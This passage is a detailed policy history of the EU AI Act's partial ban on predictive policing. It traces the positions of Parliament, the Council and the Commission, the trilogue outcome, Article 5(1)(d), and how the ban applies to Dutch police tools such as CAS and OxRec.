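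CCIA Europe objected that Parliament had extended the lists of prohibited and high-risk uses so broadly that "useful AI applications" would face strict requirements or even a ban. It accused members of abandoning the Act's risk-based structure and its aim of promoting AI in Europe. The remarks that Computer Weekly quoted were about the whole text and did not mention predictive policing. The objection has some force against the crime prediction ban, since the article could have outlawed card-fraud detection, which is useful. It is weaker against a ban on police scoring people for crimes they have not committed, because Parliament opposed that practice on principle, whether or not it was useful.

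Parliament kept the Commission's division into prohibited, high-risk and other systems, so the charge that it had abandoned the risk-based structure is an exaggeration. It did loosen one part. A use listed in Annex III would count as high-risk only if it posed a "significant risk" to health, safety or fundamental rights, and the provider would make that assessment first. Daniel Leufer of Access Now told Computer Weekly that a similar opt-out in the Council's text gave providers a strong incentive to declare themselves exempt, and that Parliament's version was "much worse". The same problem could have arisen with police tools that Annex III covered but the ban didn't, especially tools a force had built itself.

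### The plenary vote

The full Parliament adopted the text on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, as Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position and confirm ban on remote biometric* reported. It made no changes to the committees' version, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). Members therefore adopted the crime prediction ban that the groups had agreed in the spring, including the words about administrative offences.

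Biometric identification was again the main dispute. The EPP tried and failed to allow live facial recognition in cases such as terrorist attacks and missing people, according to Biometric Update's *EU Parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates*. HowTheyVote.eu's *Amendments* (2023) lists separate votes on live identification and on the use of recorded footage.

Whether Amendment 224 also had its own vote is uncertain but unlikely, because the groups had promised in the April deal not to table alternatives, except on biometrics. Members probably approved the crime prediction ban together with most of the other committee amendments. The 499 votes therefore show broad support for the negotiating position and at least a willingness to accept the ban as part of it, but they do not show that all 499 members wanted to ban predictive policing.

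The minutes of the sitting, in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), record that members approved the amendments and then agreed to Tudorache's request to send the file back to committee for negotiations with the other institutions. The first trilogue began that evening.

EDRi's statement on the day, which EUbusiness (2023) republished, welcomed the protections in Parliament's "official position" and listed predictive policing among the harmful uses that members had voted to ban. This was accurate. Fair Trials' *EU Parliament approves landmark AI law*, published the next day, referred instead to a "finalized text" and to the first ban of its kind in Europe. Ferris called it "a historic result" and again said that the ban "will protect people". But the same page said that the text would next go to trilogue, where Parliament's negotiators could still trade away some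 or all of the ban.

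## The Council's text, the Commission's stance and the outcome

The member states' governments had settled their position six months before Parliament voted, and it contained no ban on predictive policing. Their ambassadors agreed the text unanimously on 18 November 2022, according to a cover note from the Council of the European Union, and ministers adopted it on 6 December as the Council's general approach. The text kept predictions about individuals on the high-risk list, where the Commission had put them. It would have let police use AI to assess a person's risk of offending or reoffending, or to predict crimes by profiling people, as long as the system met the Act's requirements.

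The governments extended other bans. They applied the ban on social scoring to private companies as well as public authorities, and widened the ban on exploiting vulnerable people to cover those in a difficult social or economic situation.

The Council explained why it treated police AI as high-risk in recital 38, most of which repeats the Commission's wording. It accepted that these tools can lead to surveillance, arrest or loss of liberty. It also said that the presumption of innocence could suffer if a system was not "sufficiently transparent, explainable and documented". Testing and documentation can fix that problem, but they could not have met the co-rapporteurs' objection to forecasting itself.

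### The high-risk list and the Dutch systems

The Council deleted two of the Commission's law enforcement entries from Annex III. One covered tools that police use to detect deepfakes. The other, point 6(g), covered crime analytics about people. Without it, no specific duties would have applied to software that searched large data sets for hidden links between suspects, unless the software also profiled them.

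The cover note lists these deletions without explaining them. It says other changes give police an "appropriate level of flexibility" and protect sensitive operational data, and the deletions may have had the same motive. For future deletions, the Council's text allowed the Commission to remove an entry only if the systems no longer posed significant risks and the removal did not lower the overall level of protection. The governments did not explain how crime analytics would have met these conditions.

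The Council also narrowed the definition of AI to machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based" approaches. A system that only carried out rules written by people would not count. This would almost certainly have excluded Amsterdam's Top600, which compares arrest totals with thresholds that officials chose. The Crime Anticipation System (CAS), the Dutch police's grid-based map, would have counted as AI because its later version used logistic regression, which recital 6a gives as an example of machine learning.

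CAS would not have been a high-risk system merely because it qualified as AI. A critic could still have cited point 6(e) if CAS counted suspects living nearby, but the Council had reworded that entry slightly in the police's favour. It now covered systems intended to predict offences by profiling people, or intended "to assess" the past criminal behaviour of people or groups. The police could have replied that they intended CAS to assess map squares, not people or groups.

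### Exemptions for the police

The Council's text exempted law enforcement systems, and the police forces using them, from registration in the EU database. Of the exemptions, this one mattered most for people whom police score. The Council also let anyone who suspected a breach of the Act complain to the national supervisor, but people are unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know exists.

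Police could also have started using a high-risk system before it had passed its conformity assessment if there was an urgent public security reason or an imminent threat to someone's life. They would have had to request authorisation during or soon after the use, and to stop and discard the results if the supervisor refused. The rule is sensible for a hostage crisis but suits crime prediction less well, because deleting a score does not undo a search that police carried out based on it.

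Two further provisions would have helped police forces. Police could have tested high-risk systems on people without their consent if seeking consent would have made the test impossible, provided the test did not harm those people. The high-risk rules would have applied to systems already in service only if their design or purpose later changed significantly, so a force could have kept using an old scoring tool unchanged without meeting those rules.

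A system in Annex III would escape the high-risk rules if its output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Daniel Leufer of Access Now had criticised this opt-out, but it was narrower than it looked. Under recital 32, information from profiling people should not normally count as accessory, and the examples given of accessory systems are translation and document management. A police force would have struggled to argue that a risk score was comparable to these.

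### National security

The Council's general approach excluded any AI system from the AI Act to the extent that someone sold or used it for military, defence or national security purposes, "regardless of the type of entity" involved. A police unit or private contractor working on national security would therefore have been exempt even from the Act's bans. The Commission and Parliament excluded only systems used exclusively for military purposes.

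Several member states wanted the exemption, Agence Europe reported. The governments' legal reason was that the EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. The treaties do say this, but they do not specify where national security ends and policing begins. The governments also said that national security work has its own operational needs and national rules.

Griff Ferris of Fair Trials had warned in May 2023 that the exemption would undermine the Act's other protections. The Council's text partly addressed this concern. If police used a security service's system for law enforcement or public security, the Act would apply and the police would have to make the system comply. They could not have avoided the Act simply by moving a burglary-prediction tool to another agency.

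Terrorism is a harder case because a unit that scores people on their risk of planning an attack does both police work and national security work. The Council did not define national security or specify who decides whether an activity qualifies, so a supervisor might have had to accept the government's own description. Ferris's warning was therefore well founded for counter-terrorism and extremism, but much less so for ordinary crime.

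### The Commission in June 2023

Commissioners Margrethe Vestager and Thierry Breton both spoke when Parliament debated its text on 13 June 2023, the day before the vote, but neither mentioned crime prediction, according to the transcript in the European Parliament's *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2023). Both co-rapporteurs had just raised it. One of them, Tudorache, told the chamber, "We don't want predictive policing in the European Union, full stop." His statement was broader than the article he was defending, which did not cover maps built only from crime reports.

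Vestager praised the risk-based approach in general, calling it "future-proof". Breton was glad that Parliament had kept it and welcomed new elements, including those on high-risk classification, governance and innovation. He did not mention the longer list of bans and spent much of his speech on generative AI.

Vestager came closest to the subject in her closing remarks, when she spoke of balancing freedom from surveillance against knowing that "the police can do their job" if the worst happens. She was probably replying to the many members who had talked about facial recognition, though the remark could suggest sympathy for police tools. She said the Commission would be an "honest broker" between Parliament and the Council in the coming talks. The commissioners neither defended the high-risk approach to crime prediction nor moved towards a ban, and the Commission's formal position remained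 its 2021 proposal.

The three institutions entered the trilogues with these positions:

| | Commission (2021) | Council (December 2022) | Parliament (June 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual prediction | High-risk | High-risk, with exemptions for police | Banned |
| Place-based prediction | No specific rules for maps built only from crime reports | No specific rules for maps built only from crime reports | Not banned if built only from crime reports; probably banned if it used suspects' addresses |
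| National security | Not exempt | Exempt from the whole Act | Not exempt |

The positions on crime maps were closer than the public argument suggested. The main disagreements were over individual prediction and national security.

### The trilogues

Negotiators left these disagreements until last. At the first trilogue, on 14 June, the institutions only set out their priorities, according to an October note from the Spanish Council presidency (Council of the European Union, 2023). In July they agreed on some less controversial parts. At the third meeting, in early October, they failed to agree on the high-risk list or the Act's scope.

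The presidency then held back the police entries in Annex III so that negotiators could discuss them together with the bans in Article 5. It put "Prohibitions, law enforcement and national security" on the agenda for the 24 October meeting as a single topic. Negotiators could therefore include a concession on crime prediction in a bargain over facial recognition or national security, though it is unclear which concessions were exchanged for which.

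Spain circulated compromise provisions on law enforcement on 24 November, according to IAPP's *European Council presidency circulates AI Act compromise text* (2023). Four days later, a civil society statement, ENAR's *Council risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (2023), warned that partial bans on practices such as predictive policing were "likely to legitimise rather than limit" them. This is doubtful as a matter of law, since under recital 41 of the Council's text, high-risk status did not make a system's use lawful under other rules, such as data protection law. The warning is more plausible politically, because a police force can tell its critics that its software meets the EU's requirements.

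The final talks began on 6 December, with a first session of 22 hours. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* reported that the Council was prepared to make concessions but wanted to give "as little ground as possible" on security. The resulting deal banned only "some cases of predictive policing for individuals", according to Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act agreed at political level*. It also included the national security exemption. Parliament and the Council formally adopted the Act in 2024, using the agreed text rather than the one Parliament had voted for in June 2023.

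### What Article 5(1)(d) bans

The final ban, Article 5(1)(d), prohibits selling, putting into service or using AI to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence, if the assessment is "based solely on" profiling the person or on assessing their personality traits and characteristics. The article omits Parliament's references to administrative offences, groups, past criminal behaviour and the person's location.

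*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, gives examples of systems the ban may cover. A system that predicts terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status is presumably banned. A police tool that rates children as likely offenders because a sibling or friend has a high score is probably banned too. Recital 42 of the Act lists further characteristics, including number of children, level of debt and place of residence. Place of residence is close to Parliament's phrase "the person's location", but it is a fact about a person and does not extend the ban to crime-prediction maps.

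The meaning of "solely" is uncertain because profiling is a broad term. On a strict reading, the ban applies to any computer that scores a person from their police file, whatever the file contains, because the computer is only profiling them. The Commission reads "solely" more loosely and accepts that other elements may take a system outside the ban if they are "real, substantial and meaningful". It points in particular to objective facts that the authorities have already established.

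A tool like RTI-G, the Dutch police's violence score, would be banned if it used only age, background and address. If it also used recorded assaults, the police could argue that these were objective facts, and a critic could reply that a past assault is not evidence of a future one. The guidelines leave such cases to individual assessment and are not binding, so the courts will have to decide.

The article also expressly exempts AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a criminal activity, where that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the activity. The facts and the human assessment have to come first, so a detective who has witness statements against a suspect may use AI to help evaluate them, but may not start with a score and then look for reasons to believe it. A system that police use under this exception counts as high-risk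 and needs trained human oversight.

A tool classed as high-risk can still be unreliable. The Commission cited OxRec, which the Dutch probation service used to predict reoffending, as an example of systems that bring opportunities for law enforcement. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that an investigation later found OxRec had misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, relied on outdated data and breached privacy law. The probation service had been using OxRec about 44,000 times a year, and the justice ministry told the service to fix the tool or stop using it. Article 5(1)(d) may well not cover OxRec, since the tool assesses people after an offence and probation officers can combine its score with the facts of the case.

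The Commission's guidelines restore part of what Parliament lost. The ban applies whether a system assesses one person or several at once, so police could not avoid it by scoring a family together. Article 5(1)(d) does not cover predictions of administrative offences, but the Commission gives an example of banned social scoring modelled on the Dutch child benefit scandal. In the example, a tax authority profiles claimants using low income, dual nationality and social behaviour to look for benefit fraud.

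### Crime maps after the guidelines

The guidelines place location-based crime prediction outside the ban if it does not profile individuals, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #25* (2025) adds that the ban can apply when a system uses location data to profile a person. Article 5 therefore allows a map showing a high risk of burglary on a street, but it may prohibit software that gives a resident a higher score for living there.

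This probably puts both versions of CAS outside the ban, even the one that counted suspects' addresses, because the system scored squares rather than people. Confusingly, the Commission mentions CAS, under the wrong name, in a footnote to its discussion of individual crime prediction.

The Future of Privacy Forum also overstates the scope of the high-risk category when it writes that a system which fails to meet all the conditions of the ban "will be classified as a high-risk AI system". The high-risk entry that the Commission cites concerns the risk of a person offending, so a map built only from burglary reports is neither prohibited nor high-risk. Article 5(1)(d) also does not stop an officer from treating someone's presence in a coloured square on such a map as grounds for a search. Other laws on police powers and discrimination would have to prevent that.

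### Fair Trials' verdict and the law today

Ferris called the partial ban "a small victory" that went some way towards acknowledging the harm, but said the Act "panders to police, government and industry". Fair Trials' *Partial ban on ‘predictive’ policing and crime prediction systems* appeared before the final text was public, so it could not assess the word "solely", but it correctly identified the omission of crime maps, the police's exemption from the public database and the national security exemption.

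It also said that an early Council compromise was too vague to have banned any discriminatory system then in use in Europe. This must refer to a draft from the trilogues, since the general approach contained no such ban. If the description is accurate, Parliament's negotiators won a concession in the last weeks, because the final article would ban at least some tools that score people on personal characteristics alone.

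The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's federal network regulator. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes that penalties for breaking it could be imposed from 2 August that year. The national security exemption still has no clear boundary because, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out, the guidelines do not explain how to tell national security from law enforcement. A system sold for both purposes must comply with the Act.

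Tools that fall outside the ban may also be exempt from the high-risk rules for years. The long grace periods cover only systems already in service when the rules start to apply. Statewatch's *EU’s secretive “security AI” plans need critical, democratic scrutiny, says new report* therefore overstates the exemption by describing it as total until at least 2031 for high-risk systems used by EU and national authorities. The grace periods do not suspend the bans in Article 5.

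The Commission has since proposed amending the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its proposal left the prohibited practices unchanged, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Several political groups and governments then proposed additional prohibitions, mainly on intimate deepfakes and child sexual abuse material.
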